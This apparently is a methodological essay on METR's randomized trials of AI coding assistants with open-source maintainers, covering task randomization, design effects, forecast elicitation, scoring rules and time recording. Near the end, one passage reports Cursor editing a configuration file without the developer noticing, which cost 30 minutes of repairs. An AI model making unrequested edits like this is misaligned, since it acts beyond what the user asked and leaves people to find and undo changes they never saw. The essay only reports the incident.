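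According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), participant Quentin Anthony attributed the slowdown to how developers approach the tools, which he said they treat "more like a magic bullet", rather than to a lack of skill. Knowing when to stop relying on a tool is arguably itself a skill that people learn through practice. Anthony's own issues took 38% less time with AI, and he was one of four participants whom AI appeared to speed up. Each person's result rests on at most 28 issues, so some of the differences between participants are probably due to chance.

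Later trials could get better evidence about the effect of experience with the tool at fairly low cost. METR's exit survey asked developers how many hours they had used Cursor before the trial, with answers in broad bands such as 10 to 100 hours. Researchers could instead ask at enrolment and check the answers against the tool's usage records. They could also randomly assign some developers to several weeks of paid practice before timing begins. This would separate the effect of practice from the characteristics of people who choose to practise, but a trial would need many more developers than METR's 16 to detect a modest difference.

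### Which developers the sample represents

The early-2025 result applies most directly to experienced contributors to mature open-source projects who had moderate AI experience and used the tools of that time. Becker and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their participants represent most software developers. They also do not claim that AI helped none of the participants, or that people with much more AI experience would also slow down. Because familiarity with the code probably contributed to the slowdown, results could well differ for beginners and people new to a codebase.

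The 16 developers are not a random sample of experienced maintainers. They volunteered knowing they would have to do some of their work without AI, which may have put off people who relied on it heavily. Nobody gave this reason during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that it would make them unlikely to join another such trial. The published recruitment figures start with the developers who filled in the survey, so readers cannot tell how many others saw the invitation and ignored it, or why.

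For its late-2025 trial, METR recruited the 47 new developers from a more diverse set of repositories, including smaller, newer and less mature ones. Participants were still experienced, with a median of ten years in open source. The broader sample can represent more kinds of work, but it makes the two trials harder to compare, because the people, projects and pay all changed along with the tools. The ten developers who took part in both trials allow a closer comparison, although they include only people who were willing to return.

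Readers can judge how far a result applies to them only if researchers describe the participants in detail. *Experimental context classification* (2005) proposed a standard description of participants' experience and their incentives for taking part, because apparently identical software experiments kept producing different results. Researchers testing AI tools should report participants' experience with the repository and with the tools separately, since a maintainer can be an expert in one and a beginner in the other. They should give medians or individual figures alongside averages. They should also publish how many people they invited, how many left at each stage and why, and how many issues each participant completed in each condition.

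METR has published much of this for the early-2025 trial, including its recruiting material and a table of participants. It has also released the data from both trials, so outsiders can check how much the results depend on particular people. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a separate effect for each developer from the later data. Issues took about 6% less time with AI across the whole sample, and about 25% less for the developer who appeared to gain most.

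## Listing the tasks and randomizing them

METR asked each developer it recruited for its early-2025 trial to list the work they wanted to do over the coming weeks. A coin flip then decided, for each issue on the list, whether the developer could use AI. The comparison is fair only if developers list their work before the coin flips.

### From the list to the coin flip

Becker and colleagues reprint the instructions METR gave developers. Developers began by collecting issues in any convenient format, such as a spreadsheet, an email or a project board. METR wanted at least ten issues from each person, totaling 20 to 40 hours of work.

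For every issue, the developer wrote a description and labelled the work as a bug fix, a new feature, an exploration or a refactor (reorganizing code without changing what it does). The developer then estimated how long the issue would take without AI, and how long it would take using AI as well as they could. In the later part of the trial, METR also asked developers to rate their experience with that type of task (from 1 to 5) and how much of the work they could do from memory (from 1 to 3).

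METR preferred issues that take two hours or less, and ideally wanted none that take more than four. Developers could split larger jobs into steps and list each step as an issue.

The developer then sent the list to METR, where a researcher assigned each issue by a simulated fair coin flip and shared the results at a kickoff meeting. Because METR flipped the coin, developers could not secretly redo a flip they disliked.

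Developers created some of the listed issues during the trial, and METR randomized issues in batches. Adding a task late does no harm if, before the task is randomized, the developer describes it and estimates how long it will take. In the late-2025 trial, METR again had developers submit a description of each task before they learned its condition.

### Why the task must come before the assignment

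Suppose a developer has two kinds of work in equal amounts. Writing a set of tests takes 60 minutes by hand and 30 with AI, while tracking down a difficult bug takes 120 minutes either way. If the developer lists the tasks before randomization, each condition gets about half of each kind. The average task then takes about 75 minutes with AI and 90 without, or 17% less time with AI.

Now suppose the developer uses the same tool but picks each task after seeing the coin flip. If they write tests when they can use AI and track down bugs when they can't, the average is 30 minutes with AI and 120 without, so AI appears to cut the time by 75%. If they save the difficult bugs for AI in the hope that it will help, the average is 120 minutes with AI and 60 without, so AI appears to double the time.

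Rewording a task after the flip causes a subtler version of this problem. A developer who can use AI might turn "fix repeated exclamation marks" into a wider clean-up of how the function handles punctuation. The task then takes longer and produces more, but the trial records only the extra time. Splitting a task after the flip is also risky. A developer who learns that a four-hour feature must be done without AI could redefine it as its first two hours and leave the rest for another day, which would make work without AI look faster than it is.

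Fixing the description in advance prevents obvious changes to the task, but the developer still decides what counts as finished. METR told developers they could keep descriptions short because its staff did not need to understand them. Developers therefore left much of each task's definition unwritten. One participant told Becker and colleagues that without AI, they would have put less effort into getting the project's Python tooling right. Another said some tedious changes seemed worth making only with AI. Others reported no difference, including one who said they already knew from experience how the change should look.

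Becker and colleagues found that developers who noticed their AI-allowed issues growing in scope slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra scope had caused the slowdown in this trial. This evidence is weak because it depends on participants' impressions after the trial ended. The problem came up again in the late-2025 trial, where some developers told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for example in how much documentation or testing they included.

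A more detailed task description would leave developers less freedom to change a task's scope after randomization. Before randomization, the developer could write down which inputs must work, which tests to add and whether the documentation needs to change. This takes time, and maintainers often don't know what a fix involves until they start. But even two or three lines would let a researcher check later whether the developer had done the listed task or a larger one.

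### What each condition allows

On AI-allowed issues, developers in the early-2025 trial could use any AI tool, in any amount, or none. On AI-disallowed issues, they had written instructions not to use "any AI tooling". This rule clearly covers chat tools and agents, but some common programming tools are harder to classify.

The ban on language-model autocomplete on AI-disallowed issues matters because, as Becker and colleagues report, developers used it on the vast majority of AI-allowed issues. If METR had permitted it in both conditions, the trial would have measured what chat tools and agents add for someone who already has AI autocomplete, rather than the effect of AI as a whole on completion time. The narrower question is reasonable and, for many developers today, more practical.

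Developers could use search engines in both conditions. Programmers relied on search long before language models, so banning it would have made the AI-disallowed condition slower than ordinary work without AI. But some search engines now place a generated answer above the links. A developer who reads that answer in the AI-disallowed condition gets some help from a language model, which shrinks the difference between the conditions. *ChatGPT* (2026), a laboratory experiment on unfamiliar code, had a similar rule that let both groups use the web but only one use ChatGPT. Future trials could keep search and ask participants to turn off generated answers where the search engine lets them.

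### Access to AI and use of AI

The trial estimates the effect of allowing developers to use AI, which may differ from the effect of using it. If developers used AI on only one in ten of the issues where it was allowed, even a very useful tool would hardly change the average.

In the early-2025 trial, the difference between access and use was modest. Becker and colleagues labelled 44 valid screen recordings of AI-allowed issues and found that developers prompted no model in about 16% of them. If permission changed the completion time only when a developer prompted a model, the average slowdown of 19% would come from the other 84% of issues, where the slowdown would be about 23% (0.19/0.84). This figure is rough because autocomplete may have affected some issues on which nobody wrote a prompt, and the labelled recordings are disproportionately short.

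Developers choose whether to use AI on the issues where it is allowed. Comparing the issues where they used it with those where they didn't would not give the effect of using AI, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Records of ordinary work have the same problem.

Becker and colleagues point out that permission to use AI should not slow down a developer who aims only to finish quickly and judges correctly when the tool will help, because that developer can always work without it. If access really slowed down the developers in their study, they either misjudged the tool or cared about something besides speed, such as reducing effort.

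Whether the effect of access or the effect of use matters more depends on the decision. A company buying licences controls access, but its employees decide when to use the AI, so it needs to know the effect of access. A developer deciding whether to give a particular bug to an agent needs to know the effect of use on that kind of bug, and would need a trial that required AI use on some issues.

### Is "AI allowed" one treatment?

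Some critics of the early-2025 trial object that its treatment was not standardized. One developer might paste questions into a chat window while another had an agent edit several files, and both would count as AI-allowed. If agents saved time and chat wasted it, the average could show no effect even though each tool had one.

Becker and colleagues' labelled recordings confirm that developers' use of AI varied. Developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 34% of AI-allowed issues, the same model in its "thinking" mode on 25%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23% and GPT-4o on 11%, with a few uses of other models. Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of AI-allowed issues and its chat on 48%. Some participants also switched from their usual editor to Cursor for AI-allowed work. The switch probably does not explain the slowdown, since AI slowed developers with comparable editors in both conditions by 24%.

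Other researchers have fixed the tools in advance. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes two such experiments. In the Google trial by Paradis and colleagues, engineers had code completion, an AI paste feature and a chat tool either all on or all off. In an experiment by Weber and colleagues, 24 participants did three Python tasks with a different kind of help on each: Copilot, a chat tool or ordinary web search. Fixing the tool makes the cause of any difference in results much clearer, and another team can repeat the experiment as long as the tool still exists.

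An open treatment loses some of that clarity but is more realistic. Developers choose tools to suit the issue, so a trial that forced an agent on someone who wanted autocomplete would measure a way of working that hardly anyone uses. An open treatment also still works if a better model comes out during the trial. METR chose the better design for measuring how much the AI available at the time sped up real work, although an open treatment cannot show which tool was responsible.

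Researchers who want both could randomize the tool as well as permission to use AI, but each added condition leaves fewer issues for every comparison. If 246 issues were split equally among three conditions, each would have 82.

### Coin flips and blocks

The simplest method is to flip a fair coin for each issue. This works for a list of any length, and earlier results don't help anyone predict the next one. But it can leave uneven numbers of issues in the two conditions, especially for individual developers. In the early-2025 trial, one participant completed nine AI-allowed issues and two AI-disallowed ones, and another completed 12 and five.

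In blocking, the researcher sorts similar issues into groups, called blocks, and assigns half of each block to each condition. For example, a block might hold one developer's bug fixes expected to take about an hour each. Because each block contributes equally to both conditions, differences between blocks cancel out and the estimate of the AI's effect becomes more precise.

METR began with a blocking scheme but abandoned it after 25 issues because developers' lists were too short. With four labels and two size classes, a developer's issues fall into eight blocks. A list of ten would leave many blocks with one issue or none, and a single issue cannot be assigned to both conditions. Becker and colleagues kept the 25 issues in the analysis. Excluding them gives a slowdown of 20% instead of 19%.

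A simpler form of blocking could have worked with short lists, because it needs only two issues at a time. The researcher ranks a developer's issues by forecast length, pairs neighbours, and flips a coin for each pair to decide which issue allows AI. If the developer drops one issue, though, the pair no longer makes a comparison. A developer who submits issues one by one can also work out the second assignment from the first. Submitting both issues before the flip prevents this.

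Becker and colleagues checked how evenly the issues were split between conditions. Developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 with AI disallowed. A fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The imbalance reduces precision very little, since 246 issues split this way give about as much information as 243 split equally.

A difference in difficulty between the two groups of issues would matter more. Before the coin flips, developers forecast how long each issue would take without AI. The forecasts averaged 116 minutes for issues later assigned to the AI-allowed group and 106 minutes for those assigned to the AI-disallowed group. The p-value for this difference is 0.28, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in 28% of such trials. Becker and colleagues conclude that the randomization succeeded.

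That conclusion is fair for the randomization, but it doesn't mean the two sets of issues were equally hard. The AI-allowed issues were about 9% longer by the developers' own forecasts, which is a large gap when the estimated effect is 19%. The main analysis therefore adjusts for the forecasts. The check also covers only completed issues. Checking every issue METR assigned would test the randomization better, because developers dropped some issues after learning whether AI was allowed.

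### Assigning whole developers

A trial can also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either with AI or without it throughout. Developers then don't have to switch between conditions or decide whether to risk being assigned to do a particular task without AI. METR listed this in February 2026 as one possible replacement for its design. It expects the mewthod to reduce selection effects among tasks but worsen them among developers, since half of the participants would have to give up AI completely. Randomizing by developer would also make an effect harder to detect.

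Randomizing developers instead of issues reduces precision because one person's issues tend to resemble each other. Some developers are fast, and some always take twice as long as they expect. Randomizing issues spreads a slow developer's work across both conditions, so much of the slowness cancels out, whereas randomizing developers puts all of that work in one condition.

Let m be the number of issues per developer. Let ρ (rho) be the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in completion times that comes from differences between developers. If each issue's time has variance σ² and any two issues by the same developer have covariance ρσ², then the average of one developer's issues has variance

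(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that m unrelated issues would give. The second is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance becomes because issues from the same developer are similar. Dividing the number of issues by the design effect gives the number of unrelated issues that would be equally informative.

The early-2025 trial had 246 issues from 16 developers, or about 15.4 each. If ρ were 0.2, the design effect would be 1 + 14.4 × 0.2, or about 3.9. The 246 issues would then provide as much information as about 63 independent issues, and confidence intervals would be about twice as wide. The trial's actual interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. Doubling its width on the logarithmic scale used in the analysis gives a range from about 12% less time to 62% more, which would not have shown the direction of the effect.

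The unequal lists in this trial would increase the loss, because the longest lists count most. The formula can account for this by replacing the average m with a weighted average, the sum of the squared list lengths divided by the total number of issues. The weighted average is 18.1, which would make the 246 issues equivalent to about 56 independent ones.

The value of 0.2 is an illustration, and good forecasts could lower it. The relevant ρ is the similarity among a developer's issues that remains after the analysis accounts for their expected length. If one maintainer takes on short fixes and another takes on long features, forecasts capture most of that difference. Becker and colleagues found that the developer's identity explained very little of the variation that remained after they included forecasts. If ρ were 0.05 and every developer had the same number of issues, the 246 issues would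 provide about as much information as 143 independent ones. Developer-level assignment would still reduce precision considerably, but a trial with more developers could tolerate the loss.

Adding people helps much more than adding issues. At ρ = 0.2, a developer who completes 15 issues contributes about as much information as four unrelated issues, and more issues from the same person can never raise that above five. If each person does only one task, as is usual in trials that give everyone the same exercise, m is 1 and the design effect disappears. These trials still have to recruit enough people for differences in skill to average out, which is why Peng and colleagues and the Google team each needed nearly a hundred.

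### The order of work and carry-over

Participants in the early-2025 trial received their assignments in batches and worked in any order they liked, sometimes on several issues at once. METR had said in its recruiting material that it would slightly randomize the order, but it dropped the idea and told developers before they began.

When developers can choose when to work on each issue, the assigned condition can influence that choice. Becker and colleagues give the example of developers who do AI-disallowed issues while they have energy and leave the AI-allowed ones until they are tired. Suppose that AI saves 10% of the time but tiredness adds 10% to every AI-allowed issue. The measured time would be 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the time without AI, a saving of only 1%. No participant reported working this way, but Becker and colleagues could not see everyone's full schedule and do not rule it out.

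Imposing a random order would solve the problem but make the work somewhat less realistic, since maintainers have to respond to urgent bugs and some changes depend on others. A less restrictive option is to hide each assignment until the developer has chosen the issue and is ready to start. The developer still sets the order but cannot base it on the condition. The researchers would then need to watch for issues that developers abandon as soon as they see the assignment.

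Carry-over is a separate problem, in which work done under one condition changes how long later work takes under the other. It can bias the estimate in either direction. What a developer learns with AI's help can speed up later AI-disallowed issues, which makes AI look less useful than it is. But if the developer accepts an agent's code without fully understanding it, later AI-disallowed issues can take longer, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Splitting a large feature into several issues makes both effects more likely, because the pieces touch the same code and can be assigned to different conditions.

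Borg and colleagues provide some evidence on whether using AI for one task affects later tasks through the code it leaves behind. In late 2024 they ran a two-phase experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned new participants to extend one of the resulting programs without AI. They found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between participants who extended programs written with AI and those who extended programs written without it.

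This makes it less likely that AI-assisted code slows down whoever works on it next. But the second group were newcomers who had written neither version. Much of a maintainer's usual speed in their own repository comes from having written the code, and the experiment could not detect a loss of that familiarity. The experiment also mostly predates coding agents.

Researchers can limit carry-over by treating closely related issues as one unit and giving them the same condition. This reduces the number of independent assignments, but much less than giving each developer a single condition does. They can also record the order of work and the files changed for each issue, then check whether AI-disallowed issues take more or less time when they follow AI-allowed work on the same files. Agents that run in the background make the conditions harder to separate, because a developer may work on an AI-disallowed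 issue while an agent works on an AI-allowed one.

### The bias towards short tasks

METR preferred issues of two hours or less, which gives a more precise estimate because more issues fit into the same paid time. Forty hours covers about 20 two-hour issues but only five eight-hour ones. Developers can probably also describe small issues more accurately and better forecast how long they will take.

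The drawback is that the issues were not typical of all the work that maintainers do. Participants told Becker and colleagues that the issues were ordinary for their projects but on the small side, or, as one put it, "sampled from the small end." The lists also left out code review and design discussions, which can take up much of a maintainer's week.

Becker and colleagues are unsure whether testing small, clearly defined tasks makes AI look more or less useful than it is on a maintainer's full workload. AI tools tend to do better on such tasks, but experts are also quick at them and may need little help. Writing a prompt and checking the answer may take ten minutes whatever the size of the task, which is a third of a half-hour fix but only 2% of an eight-hour feature.

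Splitting large jobs also changes what AI can do. Outside a trial, a developer might give an agent an entire feature and review the result. If the feature enters the trial as four issues, each with its own coin flip, the chance that all four get the same condition is only one in eight. The trial then measures AI's effect on pieces of a feature, often with other pieces done by hand in between.

Limiting tasks by how long they would take without AI mattered less in early 2025, when agents rarely finished a large change in a mature repository to the project's standards. Now that agents can work for hours, such a limit excludes some of the most important cases. A job that takes two days by hand and an hour with an agent could enter the trial only in pieces. Researchers could include a few long jobs alongside the short ones and assign each long job to a condition as a whole. They could then report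 the effect by forecast length to show whether it grows or shrinks with task size.

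## Eliciting forecasts before, during and after the trial

Researchers can use forecasts to gauge how hard each issue is and whether people understand how AI affects their own speed. METR collected them at three points in its early-2025 trial. Developers estimated the length of each issue before it was randomly assigned, outside experts predicted the result during the trial, and developers estimated AI's overall effect afterward. On average, every group believed that AI saved time.

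### Two estimates for each issue

For each issue, METR asked the developer, "if you didn't use any AI tools, how long would this take you?" It then asked for a second estimate, this time assuming AI use "to the best of your ability". Becker and colleagues use the first estimate to measure the issue's difficulty, and the difference between the two is the time the developer expects AI to save.

Across all 246 issues, developers forecast an average of about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it, or 24% less. Becker and colleagues calculated this percentage by dividing one average by the other, which gives long issues more weight. For example, if a developer expects AI to cut a 30-minute issue to 15 minutes and a two-hour issue to 108 minutes, the savings are 50% and 10%, an average of 30%. But the total falls from 150 minutes to 123, which is only 18%.

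The second estimate assumes that the developer uses AI, while the AI-allowed condition only permits it. A developer might forecast that a small fix would take 20 minutes by hand and 30 minutes with AI, and would then do it by hand in either condition. The difference between the forecasts would suggest that AI adds ten minutes, but allowing AI would add no time. This mismatch makes forecasts less favourable to AI, so it can't explain why they were too optimistic about it.

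METR also didn't specify what kind of estimate it wanted. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) warns that people asked only to predict a number may give the mean, the median or some other summary of what they expect. The difference matters in programming, where a few tasks take far longer than usual. Suppose an issue reliably takes 60 minutes without AI. With AI it takes 40 minutes four times out of five, but 200 minutes the fifth time because the developer pursues an AI suggestion that doesn't work. The median with AI is 40 minutes, a third less than without it, but the mean is 72 minutes, 20% more. A developer who forecast the median correctly would still look over-optimistic when researchers compared mean times.

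A few very slow issues probably don't explain the result of the early-2025 trial, because ordinary issues would then have been quicker with AI. When Becker and colleagues ranked the completion times in each condition from shortest to longest, AI-allowed issues took longer at nearly every point. Later trials could settle the question by asking developers for both a typical time and a time they expect to exceed on only one in ten such issues.

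### Predictions from outside experts

DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, recommend collecting predictions before anyone knows the result, because people who have seen a result tend to think they expected it. Predictions also make null results more informative. If a trial finds that AI has no effect on completion time, readers learn more from it when experts had predicted a 40% saving.

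METR surveyed 34 economists, mostly academics and PhD students, and 54 machine-learning experts from leading AI companies and universities. It told them about the recruitment, the repositories, the tools and the two conditions, and said that it did not yet know the result. The economists predicted that tasks would take 39% less time with AI allowed, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38% less.

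METR's group of experts was large enough to establish average opinion. DellaVigna and colleagues collected 772 predictions from 106 people about three field experiments in Africa, and concluded that 15 to 30 forecasters should be enough for similar projects. But a precise average can still be wrong, and choosing more eminent forecasters may not help. DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found in *Predicting Experimental Results* that academic rank, citations, field and experience of the setting did not improve accuracy. METR's experts also had reason to be optimistic, since trials by Peng and colleagues and by Paradis and colleagues had both found time savings.

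The survey format can influence the answers too. DellaVigna and colleagues had some forecasters answer with a slider and randomly varied its range. The predicted effects averaged 0.21 standard deviations with the wider slider and 0.12 with the narrower one. Changing the size of the effect in a worked example made no difference. Researchers who want to compare forecasts across trials of AI tools should therefore use the same answer scale in each.

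### Ratios of speed and percentages of time

METR asked the experts to predict a ratio, which it called S:

S = average time without AI / average time with AI allowed.

An S of 2 means tasks take half as long with AI allowed, and an S of 0.5 means they take twice as long. The published results use the change in completion time instead, so these values become −50% and +100%. The table gives the early-2025 results on both scales, with the ratios calculated from the rounded percentages.

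| | Form of the answer | Change in completion time | Ratio of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, before the coin flip | Two times per issue | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers, after the trial | One ratio each | −20% | 1.25 |
| Economists | One ratio each | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts | One ratio each | −38% | 1.61 |
| Measured result | | +19% | 0.84 |

The two scales are easy to confuse because "speedup" is used for both. METR told experts that an S of 2 was a 100% speedup. In the paper, Becker and colleagues would call the same result a 50% speedup, because they use the word to mean a percentage reduction in time. They admit this is a mild abuse of language. The developers' forecast of a "24% speedup" therefore means they expected to work 32% faster.

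In the exit survey, METR asked how much AI had decreased or increased the time developers needed, but had them answer in terms of speed, entering 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it had made no difference. A developer who thought AI had cut the time by 20% should enter 1.25. If they entered 1.2, they would report a saving of only 17%, and if they entered 0.8, because the work took 80% as long, they would report a 25% increase in time. There is no sign that anyone made these mistakes, but with only 16 developers, one or two wrong entries could noticeably change the average. It would be safer to tell developers how many hours they spent on AI-allowed issues and ask how many hours the same issues would have taken without AI.

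Ratios can also mislead when researchers average them. Suppose one developer enters 2, meaning the work took half as long, and another enters 0.5, meaning it took twice as long. The average ratio is 1.25, which looks like a 20% saving in time, but on average their work took 25% longer. Researchers should convert each answer into time before averaging.

Becker and colleagues point out a related problem with the expert forecasts. An expert who thinks S is equally likely to be 1 or 2 might answer 1.5, which converts to 33% less time. But those outcomes save 0% and 50% of the time, so the expert's expected saving is 25%. The conversion therefore exaggerates the savings that uncertain experts expected, though hardly enough to turn a predicted slowdown into a prediction of 38% less time.

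### Paying experts for accuracy

METR offered to pay each expert according to the accuracy of their guess:

payment = max(0, $50 × (1 − (true S − guessed S)²)).

About a third of the experts could earn up to $100, and the rest could earn up to $50. With a true S of 0.84, an expert who guessed 1.64 was off by 0.80. The square of that error is 0.64, so the expert earned the remaining 36% of the maximum, or $18 out of $50. An expert with the same maximum who guessed 1.0, meaning no effect, was off by 0.16 and earned about $49. Anyone whose guess was off by 1 or more earned nothing.

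*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters can expect to score best by reporting what they believe. When a forecast is a single number scored by squared error, as METR's was, the best answer is the mean of the forecaster's beliefs. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the floor at zero makes their rule improper and say they chose it for simplicity.

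The floor can change which forecast pays best. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that S is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 3, for a mean of 1.8. If they report 1.8, they earn $18 if S is 1 and nothing if it is 3, for an expected payment of $10.80. If they report 1.0, they earn $50 if S is 1 and nothing if it is 3, for an expected payment of $30, so they do better by ignoring the possibility of a large speedup. Without the floor, an expert who reported 1.0 would owe METR $150 if S were 3, and their expected payment would be −$30. Reporting 1.8 would be better, with an expected payment of $2.

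This flaw probably didn't cause the experts' optimism. For an expert who guessed 1.6, the floor applies only if S is below 0.6 or above 2.6. Experts who expected AI to save time presumably thought a result below 0.6 very unlikely, since it would mean AI made tasks take at least two-thirds longer. The floor therefore mainly encouraged them to disregard very large speedups, and doing so would lower their guesses.

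METR could have avoided the problem by limiting guesses to between 0 and 4 and dividing the error by 4 before squaring it. Payments could then be negative only if S was above 4. But the incentive to guess accurately would be much weaker, because a guess of 1.64 would earn $48 and a guess of 1.0 almost $50.

### What the gap between belief and measurement shows

Chance variation is unlikely to explain the gap between developers' beliefs in the early-2025 trial and the effect METR measured. Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, where tasks take 2% longer, the measured effect differs from the developers' estimate afterwards by 22 percentage points.

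Lobentanzer (2026), in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, describes the difference between forecast and result as an error of 43 percentage points, and adds that tasks took about 56% longer than developers expected. The 56% figure is roughly 1.19 divided by 0.76, and is correct only if the developers' estimates of how long issues would take without AI were right on average.

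Developers gave different kinds of answer before and after the trial. The forecast of 24% combines 246 pairs of estimates in minutes, while the later figure of 20% combines 16 answers, one from each developer. Becker and colleagues weighted each answer by the number of issues the developer completed, so the five most active developers account for almost half of the 20% figure. The small drop from 24% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that developers learned anything from the experience.

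Poor memory may have contributed to the error in the later answers. METR held the exit interviews between one day and about six weeks after each developer's last issue. Developers had to compare many hours of work from memory with work they had never done, and some may have repeated what they had expected. But poor memory can't explain the original forecasts, which developers made before starting the issues. They already believed that AI saved time, and since nobody does the same issue twice, ordinary work gave them little reason to change their minds.

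Another possible explanation is that developers mistook easier work for faster work. One told Becker and colleagues that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudging their speed was the only reason. Developers may have misjudged the time and still preferred working with AI.

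People can also like a tool without believing that it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports a survey of 2,898 engineers who used GitHub Copilot. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour. More than 100 engineers who saved over two hours a week were neutral or dissatisfied. At least among these engineers, estimates of time saved did not simply reflect opinions of the tool.

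A trial could test both explanations with little extra work. To test memory, researchers could ask developers right after each AI-allowed issue how long it would have taken without AI, then compare those answers with the single estimate at the end. If developers also overestimated the savings right after each issue, weeks of forgetting would not be the cause. To test effort, researchers could use the ratings METR already collected, in which developers scored each finished issue from 1 (minimal effort) to 5 (maximum effort). If people confuse ease with speed, those whose effort falls most with AI should overestimate their savings most. Researchers could also check whether developers' forecasts were less optimistic for issues added late in the trial than for early ones, which would show learning without relying on memory.

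Other studies give mixed evidence on how well people judge the time AI saves them. Lobentanzer points out that participants in the 2022 Copilot trial estimated a productivity gain of about 35%, while the measured time saving was 56%. They seem to have underestimated the tool, although the confidence interval for the measured saving included their estimate. Lobentanzer also describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft notes from their conversations with patients. Of these, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but those who thought so were no more likely than the others to have a measured saving.

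*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, finds that perceived effects on productivity tend to be more positive than objectively measured ones. The studies differ in their tools and participants, so this comparison can't show how much any particular group overestimates the effect.

### What the developers' forecasts got right

The developers in the early-2025 trial were wrong about AI's average effect but fairly good at predicting which issues would take longer. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times on AI-allowed issues and 0.59 on AI-disallowed issues, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Doubling every forecast would not change these correlations, so they don't reveal errors that affect all forecasts equally.

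Developers also had some idea of where AI would help most. AI did not slow them down on issues where they forecast a time saving of at least a third, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. Becker and colleagues describe this as being calibrated in a relative way. For example, a developer might forecast time savings of 40%, 20% and 0% on three issues, when AI actually saves no time on the first, adds 20% to the second and adds 40% to the third. Each forecast is wrong by 40 percentage points, but the order is correct.

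The trial was too small to estimate effects in such subgroups reliably. If the pattern is real, a maintainer could use these forecasts to decide which issues to try with AI, but not to predict how much time AI would save. The pattern would also make the withholding of issues by some developers in METR's late-2025 trial a more serious problem, because those may well be the issues on which AI saves the most time.

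### Self-reports in 2026

The 349 technical workers in METR's early-2026 survey reported much larger gains, with medians of 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked about value in three ways. The first question was how many months respondents would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's. The second was how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The third was what fraction of last month's value they would have produced without AI. The first and third questions should imply the same gain, since someone who would have needed two months should have produced half the value in one. METR found a meaningful discrepancy between the answers to these two questions, which shows how much wording can matter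 even when questions are logically equivalent.

Respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR notes that the first figure is close to the 32% gain in speed that developers in the early-2025 trial had forecast. But those developers' tasks took longer with AI, so the match shows only that the two groups held similar beliefs.

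METR gives several reasons for caution about the reported gains. It recruited a convenience sample, partly through its staff's networks, and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have made more realistic estimates because they knew about the early-2025 result, or they may have given that result too much weight. METR also examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and it was confident both had overstated their gains.

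Records of AI use can replace some of this guesswork. METR (2026) used transcripts of Claude Code sessions to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved in January 2026. The estimated time savings were factors of about 1.5 to 13 on the tasks where they used the tool. METR considers these a soft upper bound on the true gain, partly because saving ten times as much time on the tasks people give AI does not mean they create ten times as much value.

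Subtracting the error from the early-2025 trial, about 40 percentage points, may not correct the 2026 answers. METR knows of no other study that has compared beliefs with measured effects for the same people and the same outcome. The survey respondents also did different work with much better tools, and some may now estimate their gains accurately. METR hopes to survey the respondents again and compare the gains they forecast with the gains they later report. That would show whether their answers are consistent, but checking their accuracy would still require measured times.

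## Recording time and breaking it down from screen recordings

In METR's early-2025 trial, developers timed their own work on each issue and recorded their screens as they worked. METR used the recordings to check the reported times, look for AI use on AI-disallowed issues, and see how developers spent their time.

### What to count

METR asked developers to report active time, which excludes unrelated work and time spent waiting for reviewers. A developer who works 2.5 hours on an issue over a week reports 2.5 hours. Including the waiting time would hide most of AI's effect. If an issue takes 90 minutes of work without AI and 60 with it, and the reviewer takes three days to respond either way, AI cuts active time by a third but elapsed time by less than 1%.

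According to the instructions that Becker and colleagues reprint, developers split their implementation time into two parts. Initial implementation time covers everything up to the request for review, including understanding the issue, writing the code and testing it. Post-review implementation time covers making the changes a reviewer asks for and resolving any conflicts with other people's recent work. A developer who waits three days for a review and then spends 20 minutes on changes records only the 20 minutes. If the reviewer approves the code as it is, the post-review time is zero.

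The trial's outcome is the sum of the time spent before and after review. Post-review work averaged 15 minutes on AI-allowed issues and 9 minutes on AI-disallowed ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. For issues that had not been reviewed by the end of the trial, Becker and colleagues used the average post-review time for the same condition.

Developers also entered links to the pull request and the recording, a rating of the effort involved, and notes on how the work had gone. If one pull request resolved several issues, they marked which commits belonged to which issue. On AI-allowed issues, the most important note was which models they had used and where. METR also wanted notes on mishaps, and one of its samples describes losing 30 minutes to repairs because Cursor had edited a configuration file without the developer noticing. Someone watching the recording might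 not realize that the AI tool had made those repairs necessary.

### Checking the reported times

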